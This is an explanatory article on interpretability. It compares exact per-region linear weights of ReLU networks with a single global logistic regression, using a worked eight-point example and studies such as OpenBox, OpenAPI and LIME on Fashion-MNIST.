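# Local and global linear explanations of class differences in piecewise-linear networks

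## Two linear explanations of the same class difference

A piecewise-linear neural network has hidden units that apply functions made of straight pieces. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network's input space has one axis for each input feature, such as the brightness of one pixel, and is divided into regions. Within each region, the network acts as a linear classifier that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

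Linear classifiers are among the easiest to explain because their weights show directly how each feature counts. Someone who has trained a piecewise-linear network to tell coats from pullovers can therefore explain the difference between the classes in two linear ways. One uses the weights that apply in a single linear region of the network. The other uses the weights of one linear model fitted to every coat and pullover in the data. The two explanations can disagree badly, even about whether a feature matters.

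Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, compared the two explanations on pictures of clothing. They concluded that the regional weights capture much more detail than the global ones, and that this detail leads to the network's superior accuracy. Testing this causal claim requires some care about what each set of weights is.

### Reading the weights of a linear classifier

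A linear classifier separates two classes, A and B, by computing the score w·x + b, where x is the list of feature values, w is the *weight vector*, with one coefficient for each feature, and b is a constant called the bias. The classifier assigns an input to A if the score is positive and to B if it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line for two features and a hyperplane for more. The weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

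A positive coefficient therefore means that more of the feature counts towards A, a negative one means that it counts towards B, and a zero means that the feature plays no part. Chu and colleagues call the coefficients "decision features" and take this usual interpretation from logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, two older linear classifiers. The sizes of coefficients are comparable only if the features share a unit. For example, changing a length from millimetres to metres multiplies its coefficient by a thousand without changing what the classifier does. Images are convenient to work with because their pixels all share a unit.

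Logistic regression is the standard way of getting such weights from data. It converts the score into a probability of A,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and then looks for the w and b with the lowest log loss. The log loss of one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's true class. An even guess costs 0.69. A probability of 99 per cent for the true class costs 0.01, and a probability of 1 per cent costs 4.6, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. The fit minimises the average of this cost over all examples. A *global linear model* is one linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, fitted in this manner to all training examples of the classes under comparison. Its single weight vector has to serve every one of them.

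Networks usually compute one score per class, f_A, f_B and so on, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e raised to the score of the class by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. With two classes this reduces to the logistic formula above, with f_A − f_B in place of w·x + b, so the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, read the coefficients of their own softmax model as contrasts because adding the same vector to all its weight vectors leaves the output unchanged. The explanation of what separates A from B is therefore w_A − w_B, and a pixel with the same weight for both classes contributes nothing to it, even if that weight is large.

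### From ReLU layers to one set of weights

For any particular input, each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either on, in which case it passes its input along unchanged, or off, in which case it outputs zero. The *activation pattern* is the list of which units are on and which are off. A *region* is the set of all inputs that share an activation pattern. (Authors differ on whether a unit with an input of exactly zero is on or off. The choice affects only the boundaries.)

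Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive the linear classifier for a region with a simple device: they replace each ReLU layer by a matrix. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W(0), W(1) and W(2), and bias vectors b(0), b(1) and b(2). The first hidden layer receives

z(1) = W(0)x + b(0)

The ReLUs keep the positive entries of z(1) and set the rest to zero. Multiplication by a diagonal matrix D(1) has exactly the same effect, provided that D(1) has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The layer's output is then D(1)z(1), and the second hidden layer receives

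z(2) = W(1)D(1)W(0)x + W(1)D(1)b(0) + b(1)

A matrix D(2) does the same job for the ReLUs there, and the output layer gives

f(x) = W(2)D(2)W(1)D(1)W(0)x + W(2)D(2)W(1)D(1)b(0) + W(2)D(2)b(1) + b(2)

Nothing in front of x changes as long as the activation pattern stays the same, so within the region the network is linear in x. With L hidden layers its weights are

W(L)D(L)W(L−1)D(L−1) … W(1)D(1)W(0)

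and its bias is b(L) plus each earlier bias vector multiplied by all the W and D matrices that lie above it. The linear classifier with these weights and this bias is the *regional classifier*. It is exact. Inside the region its scores are the network's scores, and there is no approximation error to estimate.

The zeros in the D matrices remove every route from input to output that runs through an off unit. If all the units in a layer are off, no route remains, so the region's linear weights are zero and the network's output is constant there. The derivation also works beyond plain ReLU layers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give an equivalent closed form and extend it to leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a constant α instead of zeroing them. For these, they put α where D would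 have a 0. They also note that convolutional layers, residual layers, skip connections and average or max pooling keep a network piecewise linear. Chu and colleagues allow activation functions with any number of straight pieces, each with its own slope and intercept.

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) bases its explanations on subsets of the hidden units, connected in paths, instead of the whole product. It argues that the sum over paths can mix evidence for a class with evidence against it. The whole product is still the right object for comparing regional with global weights, because it determines the network's decision.

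The same formulas determine the shape of a region. An input belongs to the region if every hidden unit is in the required state, which depends on the sign of that unit's input. In the first layer, this input is a linear function of x, so each condition is a linear inequality. The points that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Once the states of the first layer are fixed, the input to each second-layer unit is also linear in x, as the formula for z(2) shows, so each of these units adds another half-space. The same argument applies to every later layer. In a network with N hidden units, a region is therefore the intersection of N half-spaces. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any intersection of them, so the straight line between two inputs in a region never leaves it. Such a region is called a convex polytope, though it may extend to infinity.

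Many activation patterns occur for no input. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with two features, x and y, and two hidden units, which receive x + y + 1 and x + y. The second unit cannot be on while the first is off, so only three of the four conceivable patterns occur, and the regions form three parallel bands across the plane. Sudjianto and colleagues build a toy network with hidden layers of two and four units. Its six units allow 64 patterns, but the network has only 22 regions. In one quarter of the input space, the four units of the upper layer switch on in a fixed order as the input moves outwards, which rules out, for instance, a pattern with the last two on and the first two off. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that one linear piece of the function can comprise several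 regions, because neighbouring regions may happen to have identical weights and biases.

Differentiation gives the weights more quickly than multiplying matrices. The derivative of w·x + b with respect to x is w, so for any input in the interior of a region, the regional weights for a class are the gradient of that class's score. Sattelberg and colleagues describe the regional weight matrix as the network's Jacobian, whose row j is the gradient of output j. Deep-learning software computes gradients automatically, so explaining one input takes little computation. For two classes, the explanation is the difference of the two score gradients. The gradient of p, the probability of A, would point in the same direction, but its length would be multiplied by p(1 − p), which is close to zero wherever the network is confident, and this is a good reason to work with scores.

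### Eight points

A case small enough to solve by hand shows how far apart the two explanations can be. There are two features, x1 and x2. Class A consists of the points (4,5), (−4,5), (1,2) and (−1,2), and class B of (4,3), (−4,3), (1,0) and (−1,0). The network is

f = x2 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1)

and a positive score means A. It has two hidden units, and x2 reaches the output through a skip connection that bypasses them.

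When x1 is positive, the unit that receives x1 is on and the unit that receives −x1 is off. In the notation above, W(0) has the rows (1,0) and (−1,0), the output weights are (−1,−1), and D(1) keeps only the upper row, so their product is (−1,0). The skip connection adds (0,1), so the regional weights are (−1,1) and the score is x2 − x1. When x1 is negative, D(1) keeps only the lower row, so the product is (1,0), the regional weights are (1,1) and the score is x2 + x1. No input turns both units on, and both are off only on the line x1 = 0, which contains none of the eight points. Each region contains four points, two from each class.

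The network classifies all eight correctly. Every member of A scores 1 and every member of B scores −1.

A logistic regression fitted to the same eight points gives a global linear model of about 0.80·x2 − 2.0. Reflecting the data in the vertical axis, which changes x1 to −x1, gives the same points with the same labels. Since the log loss has a single minimum here, the best weight on x1 must equal its own negative, so it is zero. The values of x2 are 5, 5, 2 and 2 in class A and 3, 3, 0 and 0 in class B. These values mirror each other about 2.5, so the score has the form a(x2 − 2.5). Minimising log(1 + e^(−2.5a)) + log(1 + e^(0.5a)) gives a ≈ 0.80.

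| Points | Class | Network score | Logistic regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,5) and (−4,5) | A | 1 | 2.0 |
| (1,2) and (−1,2) | A | 1 | −0.4 |
| (4,3) and (−4,3) | B | −1 | 0.4 |
| (1,0) and (−1,0) | B | −1 | −2.0 |

This line classifies four of the eight points correctly, the same as random guessing would on average. Its average log loss is 0.52, lower than the 0.69 from giving both classes a probability of 0.5 at every point. Log loss depends on the probability given to the correct class, not on the number of errors, and some other straight lines classify more of these points correctly.

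The weight on x1 is zero because the points come in pairs with opposite values of x1. At the minimum of the log loss, the sum of (p − y)·x1 over all points must be zero, where y is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. With no weight on x1, the two points in each pair, such as (4,5) and (−4,5), have the same p and the same y, so their terms cancel. The regional weights on x1 for class A also average to zero, since they are −1 on the right and +1 on the left.

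The network depends on x1. Without x1, the score is x2 alone, which puts (4,3) and (−4,3) on the wrong side. Someone who had only the global model would conclude that x1 has nothing to do with the difference between the classes, because the model's weight on x1 is zero. That weight is still correct for a single straight boundary that must serve all eight points, since tilting the boundary in the x1 direction doesn't lower the log loss.

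According to Sudjianto and colleagues, a feature with large coefficients of both signs across regions has an inconsistent slope, caused either by a nonlinear effect of the feature itself or by an interaction with other features. In the eight-point case, the cause is the V-shaped effect of x1. Their measure of a feature's overall importance squares the regional coefficients before adding them up over the data, so that opposite signs cannot cancel. For the eight points, x1 and x2 each receive exactly half of the total importance.

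Averages hide opposing effects in other kinds of explanation too. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) studies curves that show a feature's average effect on a model's predictions, and it measures the variation around such a curve as the variance of the local effects. *Effector* (2024) presents a software package for these curves. In its example on rental counts, the hour of the day has the largest effect, and its average curve also hides the most variation. This hidden variation measures 96 rentals for the whole data set and falls to 55 after a split into subregions.

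### Regional classifiers and LIME

The phrase "local linear explanation" often refers to something else, namely the output of LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method from 2016 that works on any classifier. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, set out its logic. Choose an input x and define a distribution of points ξ around it. In practice this means perturbing x at random many times and recording the classifier's output for each perturbed copy. Then find the coefficients v for which the average of

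(f(ξ) − v·ξ)²

over those copies is smallest, and take v_i·x_i as the contribution of feature i. The result is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the network and carries no guarantee of matching it anywhere. Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023), in *SpecXAI*, observe that piecewise-linear networks do not need one, because they are already locally linear.

Suppose a linear surrogate with a constant term is fitted to the eight-point network around (1,2), using perturbations that are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s in each feature. The fit gives x2 its true weight of 1 for any s. The regional classifier's weight on x1 is −1, but the surrogate's is −0.95 when s is 0.5, −0.68 when s is 1 and −0.26 when s is 3. A wider spread sends more of the perturbed points across the line x1 = 0, where the slope reverses. As s grows, the weight approaches zero, which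 is its value in the global model. The surrogate can therefore fall anywhere between the regional and the global explanation, depending on the width the analyst chooses. It can also differ between points in the same region, even though they share a regional classifier. At (4,5), which is in the same region as (1,2), the weight on x1 when s is 1 is −1.00 to two decimals, compared with −0.68 at (1,2).

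The disagreement also appears in real networks. Druc and colleagues compared explanations for two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG11, and found that LIME's differed considerably from the gradient-based ones, especially in the importance given to the background. They suggest that LIME's perturbed images may be unlike anything in the training data, or that the other methods lose the background when they multiply weights by pixel values. If the multiplication is responsible, part of the disagreement comes from how those methods present their results, not from LIME's surrogate. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) computed feature importance directly from the linear pieces of networks and compared it with the results of LIME and other common methods, including SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution with a formula from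 game theory. The results differed, more so in complex cases, and where the right answer was known in advance, only the exact computation matched it. The researchers were testing their own method, however, and they concede that "importance" has several meanings, some of which would favour a different method.

Surrogates can still be useful. LIME needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works when the weights are secret. Samek and colleagues also note that it avoids some problems with gradients in deep networks, which can change much faster than the output does. But we can't use evidence for or against LIME to judge regional classifiers.

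Chu and colleagues fit the global linear model, a logistic regression, to the true labels without using the network, so it is not a surrogate either. Its weights describe how the classes differ in the data, while regional weights describe how the network separates them. For the eight points, a fit to the network's labels would produce the same line, because the network labels every point correctly. The two fits can differ when the network makes mistakes.

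There are three positions on which weights to use. Chu and colleagues explain each input by the weights of its own region, since those are exactly the weights the network applies to it. Another position is to use one global linear model, since its single set of weights covers all members of both classes. Sudjianto and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues after them, prefer to group regions and fit one linear model to each group, since a single region can be too small to reveal much about a class and a global model can average away effects that differ between regions.

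## The case for explaining within one region

One reason to favour regional weights is that the network uses them. A logistic regression fitted to all the coat and pullover pictures may label many of them as the network does while relying on different pixels.

Chu and colleagues require an explanation to be exact and consistent. It is exact if the model it describes is mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent if similar inputs get similar explanations. They found that earlier methods fell short of both requirements. A simple model trained to imitate a network has less capacity than the network, so the imitation isn't guaranteed to succeed. Methods that explain one input at a time can give very different explanations for two images that look alike and get the same prediction. Regional weights are exact everywhere and identical for all inputs in a region.

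They also argue that a regional classifier has to separate only the coats and pullovers in its own region, so its weights can reflect details that would be useless or misleading elsewhere. The effect of x1 in the eight-point example was such a detail.

### How OpenBox works

Chu and colleagues' method, OpenBox, goes through a trained network's training inputs one at a time. It runs the network on each input and records which hidden units are on. If this activation pattern is new, OpenBox multiplies out the weight matrices to get the regional classifier and stores it with the inequalities that bound the region.

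The result is a list of the regional classifiers for all *populated regions*, those that contain at least one example from the data set. The list stays manageable because there cannot be more populated regions than examples, whereas the number of possible activation patterns doubles with each added ReLU and reaches 1,024 with only ten. The list reproduces the network exactly on the training set. If a new input falls outside every region on the list, OpenBox computes the missing classifier and adds it.

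Chu and colleagues measure computation in multiplications. Their image networks had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and two outputs. Finding the activation pattern of one image takes 784 × 8 + 8 × 2 = 6,288 multiplications. Computing a new region's classifier and boundaries takes (8 × 2 + 2 × 2) × 785 = 15,700. Even if each of the 8,000 training images were in a different region, the total would be about 176 million, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second. For fixed hidden layers, the number of multiplications grows in proportion to the number of training examples and the number of features. Wider layers require more multiplications per region. With hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units and ten outputs, the same formula gives about 37 million.

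Regional weights show how the network separates the classes within a region, but not why an input belongs to that region. OpenBox explains this with what Chu and colleagues call *polytope boundary features*, which are the coefficients in the linear inequalities that define the region. There is one inequality for each hidden unit, but many are redundant because the others imply them, and OpenBox removes these before presenting the rest.

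In the eight-point network, the right-hand region has the condition x1 > 0, so its boundary features are (1,0). A full explanation of the point (4,5) would be that it lies in the right-hand region because x1 is positive, and that within this region x2 counts towards A and x1 counts against it. Both parts are needed. Without the condition, for example, a reader might assume that x1 counts against A everywhere.

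To show how the regional classifiers fit together, Chu and colleagues trained a small network on 20,000 points in the plane, which it classified with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Each region that the network's decision boundary crossed contained both classes, and its classifier supplied one straight segment of the boundary. The other populated regions were *single-class regions*, whose examples all belong to one class. Chu and colleagues say that the classifiers of these regions capture the common features of the class. This claim differs from the one about comparing examples, because a single-class region has no examples of the other class to compare with.

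### Boots and bags, coats and pullovers

The main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. Chu and colleagues chose an easy pair of classes, ankle boots and bags, and a hard one, coats and pullovers. Each class had 4,000 training images and 3,000 test images. For each pair, they trained the small network described above, with logistic regression as the baseline. They kept the networks simple because they wanted to study explanations, not maximize accuracy.

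They also trained constrained versions of both models, whose weights had to be non-negative and sparse. Accuracies for all of them were as follows.

| Model | Boot/bag, training | Boot/bag, test | Coat/pullover, training | Coat/pullover, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.847 | 0.839 |
| Network | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.907 | 0.868 |
| Constrained logistic regression | 0.772 | 0.776 | 0.711 | 0.698 |
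| The same, with class labels swapped | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.782 | 0.791 |
| Constrained network | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.867 |

For boots and bags, the unconstrained network and logistic regression are both nearly perfect. For coats and pullovers, the network is 2.9 percentage points more accurate on the test set, or about 174 fewer mistakes in 6,000 images. Its advantage on the training set is 6.0 points, so about half of that advantage does not carry over to new images.

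Chu and colleagues then displayed the weights as images, with each weight at its pixel's position. For the network, they used the classifier for the region with the most training images. On boots and bags, both models' weights were easy to read. They highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot and the upper left corner of the bag, with more detail in the network's version. On coats and pullovers, logistic regression's weights highlighted the collar and breast of the coat and the shoulder of the pullover. The network's weights were much more detailed but cluttered, and Chu and colleagues concede that they may be hard to understand.

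They attribute the extra detail to the number of images each model has to cover. Regional classifiers "only capture the difference between a subset of instances", while logistic regression has to capture "the overall difference between all instances" of the two classes. On coats and pullovers, they call the logistic regression features too general to separate the classes accurately, and they credit the network's "superior accuracy" to its more detailed features.

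The results are compatible with this explanation but only weakly support it. On boots and bags, the more detailed weights brought almost no gain in accuracy. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the ease of the task, which is reasonable, since logistic regression misclassified only 0.3 per cent of the test images. But that leaves only one pair of classes and one small network to support the claim. The network also differs from logistic regression in more than the number of images each weight vector applies to. All regions share the weight matrices that training adjusts, so the displayed weights were not fitted to the images of one region alone. And in the constrained network for coats and pullovers, the displayed region is not a small subset, since it contains over 98 per cent of the training images.

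Part of the clutter may also arise because Chu and colleagues show a separate weight vector for each class. Any intricate pattern that two class vectors share appears in both images without affecting the decision between those classes. The difference between the two vectors would show whether this had happened.

### Weights that are easier to read

The constrained network has the same number of units as the ordinary one but is trained differently. Its training procedure, which Chu and colleagues took from earlier work on understandable networks, forbids negative weights and favours solutions in which most weights are close to zero.

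Non-negativity and sparsity both simplify the product of the weight matrices. In an ordinary network, one hidden unit may give a pixel a positive weight while another gives it a negative one, and the pixel's regional weight is what remains after they partly cancel. Small differences between large opposing weights can look like noise. If all weights are non-negative, nothing cancels, and each pixel either adds to a given hidden unit or class score or leaves it unchanged. Sparsity removes many of the pixels that have little effect.

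On coats and pullovers, the constrained network's weights clearly highlighted the collar and breast of the coat and the shoulder of the pullover, the same parts that ordinary logistic regression had picked out. Test accuracy fell only from 0.868 to 0.867. This result is useful for anyone who wants readable regional weights, but it is a problem for the causal claim, because the network lost most of the clutter and hardly any accuracy. At least some of the ordinary network's extra detail was therefore unnecessary. Chu and colleagues point out that the constrained network's weights still contain more detail than those of constrained logistic regression, and they credit this detail for the network's better accuracy.

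The comparison with constrained logistic regression is somewhat unfair. Logistic regression has one weight vector, and if none of its entries can be negative, a bright pixel can never count against the positive class. Its accuracy then depends on which class is positive. It scored 0.776 on the test set with ankle boots as the positive class and 0.989 with bags. Swapping the labels of an ordinary logistic regression only reverses the signs of its weights, so its accuracy stays the same. The constrained network has an output for each of the two classes, and the difference between two non-negative weight vectors can have entries of either sign. A logistic regression with two such vectors could represent any linear classifier. On coats and pullovers, ordinary logistic regression, which scored 0.839, is therefore a better benchmark for the constrained network than the constrained versions, which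 scored 0.698 and 0.791.

Non-negative weights also make boundary features readable. If the boundary features of a hidden unit resemble an ankle boot, the unit switches on for images that are bright enough where a boot would be. In the constrained network for boots and bags, the largest region contains images of both classes and requires two hidden units to be on, one with boot-like boundary features and one with bag-like boundary features. Another region requires the boot-like unit to be off, and contains three bags and no boots. Chu and colleagues noticed that the boundary features looked much like the class weights, and took this as a sign that the hidden units had learned strongly correlated features.

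They also used the constrained weights to explain mistakes. The network classified one coat as a pullover with a probability of 0.96, apparently because a scattered mosaic pattern on the cloth matched more of the pullover's features than the coat's. It classified a pullover with a white collar and breast as a coat, with a probability that rounds to 1.00, because the dark shoulders and sleeves removed the usual evidence for a pullover. It also classified an ankle boot with bright pixels in the upper left corner as a bag, and a bag with bright pixels at the ankle and heel positions as an ankle boot. These four explanations make sense, but the cases are hand-picked, and logistic regression's collar, breast and shoulder weights might have explained similar mistakes made by that model.

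### The tests against LIME

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with the surrogate method LIME. LIME was too slow to process the full test sets in 24 hours, so they sampled 600 test images for each pair of classes.

The first test was whether the explanations reproduced the network's predictions. OpenBox matched them on every image, as its exactness guarantees. LIME came close on boots and bags but was far off on coats and pullovers, where the network's decision boundary is more complicated. LIME also predicted probabilities below 0 or above 1, because it approximates the probability with a linear function, which can go outside that range.

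To measure consistency, they found each image's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance and compared the weight vectors that explained the two. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. OpenBox scored 1 for about half the images, because the image and its neighbour lay in the same region. LIME's scores were considerably lower. The remaining images show that the guarantee stops at a region's boundary. Neighbours on opposite sides can get quite different weights, however close together they are. In the eight-point example, the two regional weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.

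Consistency is an advantage of OpenBox over LIME, but it is not a reason to prefer regional weights to global ones, because a global linear model gives every input the same weight vector and would score 1 for consistency on every image. The case for regional weights therefore has to rest on their exactness and the detail they capture.

The last test measured how useful the explanations are for changing a prediction. Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest weights in each image to zero. They then recorded the average change in the constrained network's output probability and the number of images that changed class. By both measures, zeroing the pixels OpenBox chose had more effect than zeroing those LIME chose on both pairs, and the advantage was larger for boots and bags. They say it was larger there because the network gave most of those images a probability very close to 0 or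 1. Small perturbations barely change such a probability, which leaves LIME with little to fit.

Deletion is a more demanding test than matching predictions because it changes the image. But setting pixel i to zero changes the score by −w_i·x_i, so deleting a pixel that is already black has no effect, whatever its weight. Ranking pixels by w_i·x_i would predict the effect better than ranking them by weight. And if enough pixels change, the image moves into another region, where different weights apply. The test also lacks a global baseline. Deleting the most important pixels according to logistic regression would have shown how much the regional weights add.

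### Exact weights without access to the network

OpenBox needs the network's parameters, which companies often keep secret. Outsiders can usually reach such a network only through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns predictions. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) shows that a method called OpenAPI can recover the regional weights exactly with only this access.

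Suppose that the API returns the probabilities p_c and p_k for classes c and k. Within one region, the logarithm of their ratio is linear in the input:

ln(p_c / p_k) = D·x + B

Here D is the difference between the two classes' regional weight vectors, and B is the difference between their biases. With d features, there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 inputs from the same region give enough equations to solve for them. It is hard to tell whether the inputs come from the same region, because solving the d + 1 equations gives an answer even if some inputs lie in other regions and the answer is wrong.

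Cong and colleagues solve this by adding one more equation. They sample d + 1 random points from a small cube around the input and query the API for each, which gives d + 2 equations including the one for the input itself. If all the points share the same linear classifier, the equations have a solution. Otherwise they almost certainly have none, because the extra equation would be consistent with the rest only if a random point fell exactly on one particular hyperplane, which has probability zero. When there is no solution, the method halves the cube and tries again. Unless the input lies exactly on a boundary, a small enough cube fits inside its region.

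The tests of OpenAPI used larger networks than OpenBox's, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 ReLUs and outputs for all ten classes. The network trained on Fashion-MNIST had a test accuracy of 0.865, and the one trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST reached 0.971. OpenAPI needed an average of 10.3 rounds per image for Fashion-MNIST and 10.8 for MNIST. Each round uses 785 new queries, so explaining one Fashion-MNIST image takes about 8,000 queries on average. After ten rounds, the side of the cube is about a five-hundredth of its original length.

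Methods with a fixed sampling distance have trouble because the cubes are small. If the distance is too large, the sampled points cross into other regions. If it is too small, the predictions differ by less than the computer can represent accurately. Cong and colleagues tried distances of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001. At 0.0001, a method that estimates gradients from pairs of points still crossed a boundary for 0.5 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST images and 1 per cent of the MNIST ones. They also changed LIME to fit the logarithm of the probability ratio, which removes the problem of fitting a straight line to probabilities. The modified LIME came much closer to the true weights with ordinary linear regression than with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. At very small distances, the ridge penalty outweighed the fit to the data, and the surrogate became a constant. Some of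 LIME's inexactness therefore comes from adjustable choices and not from fitting locally.

In deletion tests on 1,000 images from each data set, OpenAPI gave the best results most of the time, even though the methods it was compared with included three gradient methods that had full access to the parameters. The gradient of a class's score is exactly its regional weight vector, but those three methods process the gradient further by removing its signs, multiplying it by the input or averaging it along a path through several regions. If they start from the gradient of a probability instead of a score, and there are more than two classes, the gradient's direction can change even within a region, because it follows an average of the differences D weighted by the current probability of each rival class. Cong and colleagues weight all rival classes equally, so their explanation is constant within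 a region, but a class with almost no probability counts as much as the closest competitor.

They also applied the method to a logistic model tree, a decision tree that sorts images by the values of single pixels and then fits a logistic regression to the training images in each leaf. The tree's test accuracy was 0.870 on Fashion-MNIST, slightly above the network's 0.865, and 0.949 on MNIST, below the network's 0.971. The tree fits the description of local comparison better than the network does, because each set of its weights comes from fitting one group of examples.

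Their weight images for Fashion-MNIST highlighted familiar parts, such as the collars of coats, the shoulders of pullovers and the heels of boots. But these images average the explanations of many pictures, so the weights of a single region might not be as easy to read in a network of this size. OpenAPI also needs precise probabilities. It can't get usable equations from an API that returns only the predicted class or rounds its probabilities heavily.

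### Every region in a chosen area

OpenBox and OpenAPI explain a network's predictions for inputs that someone already has, so they cannot show what the network does between those inputs. *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* (Dethise and Canini, 2024) presents a method that finds every region in a chosen area of the input space, including regions that contain no examples.

The method encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear constraints on variables of which some must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable z, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and an auxiliary variable s. The unit's output y must equal its weighted input minus s. If z is 1, s must be zero, so y equals the weighted input. If z is 0, y must be zero, so s equals the weighted input. A standard solver then finds an activation pattern that is possible somewhere in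 the chosen area. The method excludes this pattern and runs the solver again, repeating until no patterns remain. For each pattern, it computes the regional classifier and the boundaries within which it holds.

Dethise and Canini also make features with different units comparable. They multiply each weight by the range of its feature, or by the feature's standard deviation if the range has no clear limits. The product shows how much the output changes as the feature moves across its usual values.

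One of Dethise and Canini's examples is Pensieve, a network that chooses the bit rate of streaming video. It has 25 inputs, hidden layers of 768 and 128 units, and six bit rates to choose from. They held 23 inputs at their averages and varied the other two, the amount of video in the buffer and the throughput of the connection. As expected, the chosen bit rate rose with both, but it jumped from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second, with no area in between where the network would choose 1,200. Testing individual inputs could suggest such a gap, but proving it requires a complete search.

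Another experiment used a network trained on a known function of five inputs. The function used different inputs in each of four quadrants. In one quadrant, for example, it equalled the fifth input. Ranking the inputs by the network's regional weights mostly gave the correct order, but in several regions an irrelevant input ranked above a relevant one. Since the weights describe the network exactly, these errors were in the network itself. This is a strong argument for using regional weights to debug a network, because a smoother approximation could hide such errors. But it also shows that the weights can mislead someone who wants to learn how the classes differ in reality.

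Dethise and Canini's method took between a few seconds and a few minutes on all their examples. But the number of possible patterns can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and they say the method does not apply to computer vision or language models. An exhaustive version of the coat and pullover explanation would be practical only for a very small network or a small part of the space of images.

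### The network as a decision tree

RENTT, the tree conversion by Monke and colleagues, covers the whole network instead of a chosen area. Each level of the tree corresponds to one hidden unit, and each branch to one state of that unit. Each path ends with the regional classifier for its activation pattern. A path thus contains the same conditions as OpenBox's boundary inequalities, arranged by layer, followed by the regional weights. With ReLUs, the number of branches can double at every level, so a network with hidden layers of two and three units can have up to 32 paths.

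People can follow an ordinary small tree because each node tests a single feature. RENTT's nodes test weighted sums of all the features, so Monke and colleagues do not expect people to read the tree directly. They use it to calculate each feature's importance for one decision, for a part of the input space or for the entire data set. This method can produce a global summary from exact regional weights, without fitting a separate linear model to the labels.

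They also extend the conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks and include the bias terms, which some earlier derivations left out. A max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest value in each window, becomes a set of pairwise comparisons, with six for a window of four values. The conversion is only approximate for hidden layers whose activation functions are not piecewise linear.

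Because the tree and the network compute the same function, the conversion can also be used to test other explanation methods. If a method explains the two differently, the difference must come from how the model is built, not from what it computes. Monke and colleagues emphasise that their algorithm saves time and memory, but they acknowledge that complex networks and image data can still be too demanding for it. Anyone who wants exact weights for a large image classifier will therefore usually have to compute them only for the regions that the images fall in, as OpenBox does.

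## The case for one linear model of the whole class difference

A global linear model describes how coats differ from pullovers in general, because its weights apply to every coat and every pullover. When a network spreads the two classes over many regions, each region has its own weights, and no single set describes this general difference.

A global model is also easy to check. The logistic regression that Chu and colleagues fitted to coats and pullovers classified 83.9 per cent of 6,000 test images correctly, so readers know how far to trust its weights across both classes. We can test one region's weights only on the examples in that region, which may be very few.

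Defenders of the global model can make the stronger claim that it describes most of what the network does. On coats and pullovers, logistic regression was only 2.9 percentage points less accurate than the network. But similar accuracies are weak evidence for this claim, because two classifiers can both be right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes on completely different images. To support it, defenders need to measure how much of the network's success the linear classifier shares.

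### The linear share of a network's performance

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, took such a measure from information theory. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual way of training a network. It adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples.)

Let Y be the true class of a random example, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. The mutual information

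I(F;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|F)

is the amount by which knowing the network's prediction reduces that uncertainty. A perfect classifier scores 1 bit and a coin toss scores 0. The relation to accuracy is not proportional. If mistakes are equally common in both classes, an accuracy of 80 per cent is worth 0.28 bits and one of 90 per cent is worth 0.53.

The conditional mutual information I(F;Y|L) is what the network's prediction adds for someone who already knows the linear classifier's. Nakkiran and colleagues subtract it to get what they call the performance correlation:

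μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

Dividing μ by I(F;Y) gives the *linear share*, the fraction of the network's performance that the linear classifier accounts for. The share is 1 if the network's prediction adds no information about the class beyond what the linear prediction gives. Since μ cannot exceed I(L;Y), a weak linear classifier cannot account for much of a strong network's performance.

In the eight-point example, the network classifies every point correctly, so I(F;Y) is 1 bit and the linear share equals I(L;Y). The logistic regression gets half of each class right, so its predictions carry no information about the class and its share is zero. However, the linear classifier that assigns a point to A when x2 − 0.5·x1 exceeds 1.25 gets seven of the eight points right, and its share is 0.55. The share therefore depends on which linear classifier we choose, and the one with the lowest log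 loss may not have the largest share.

### What networks learn first

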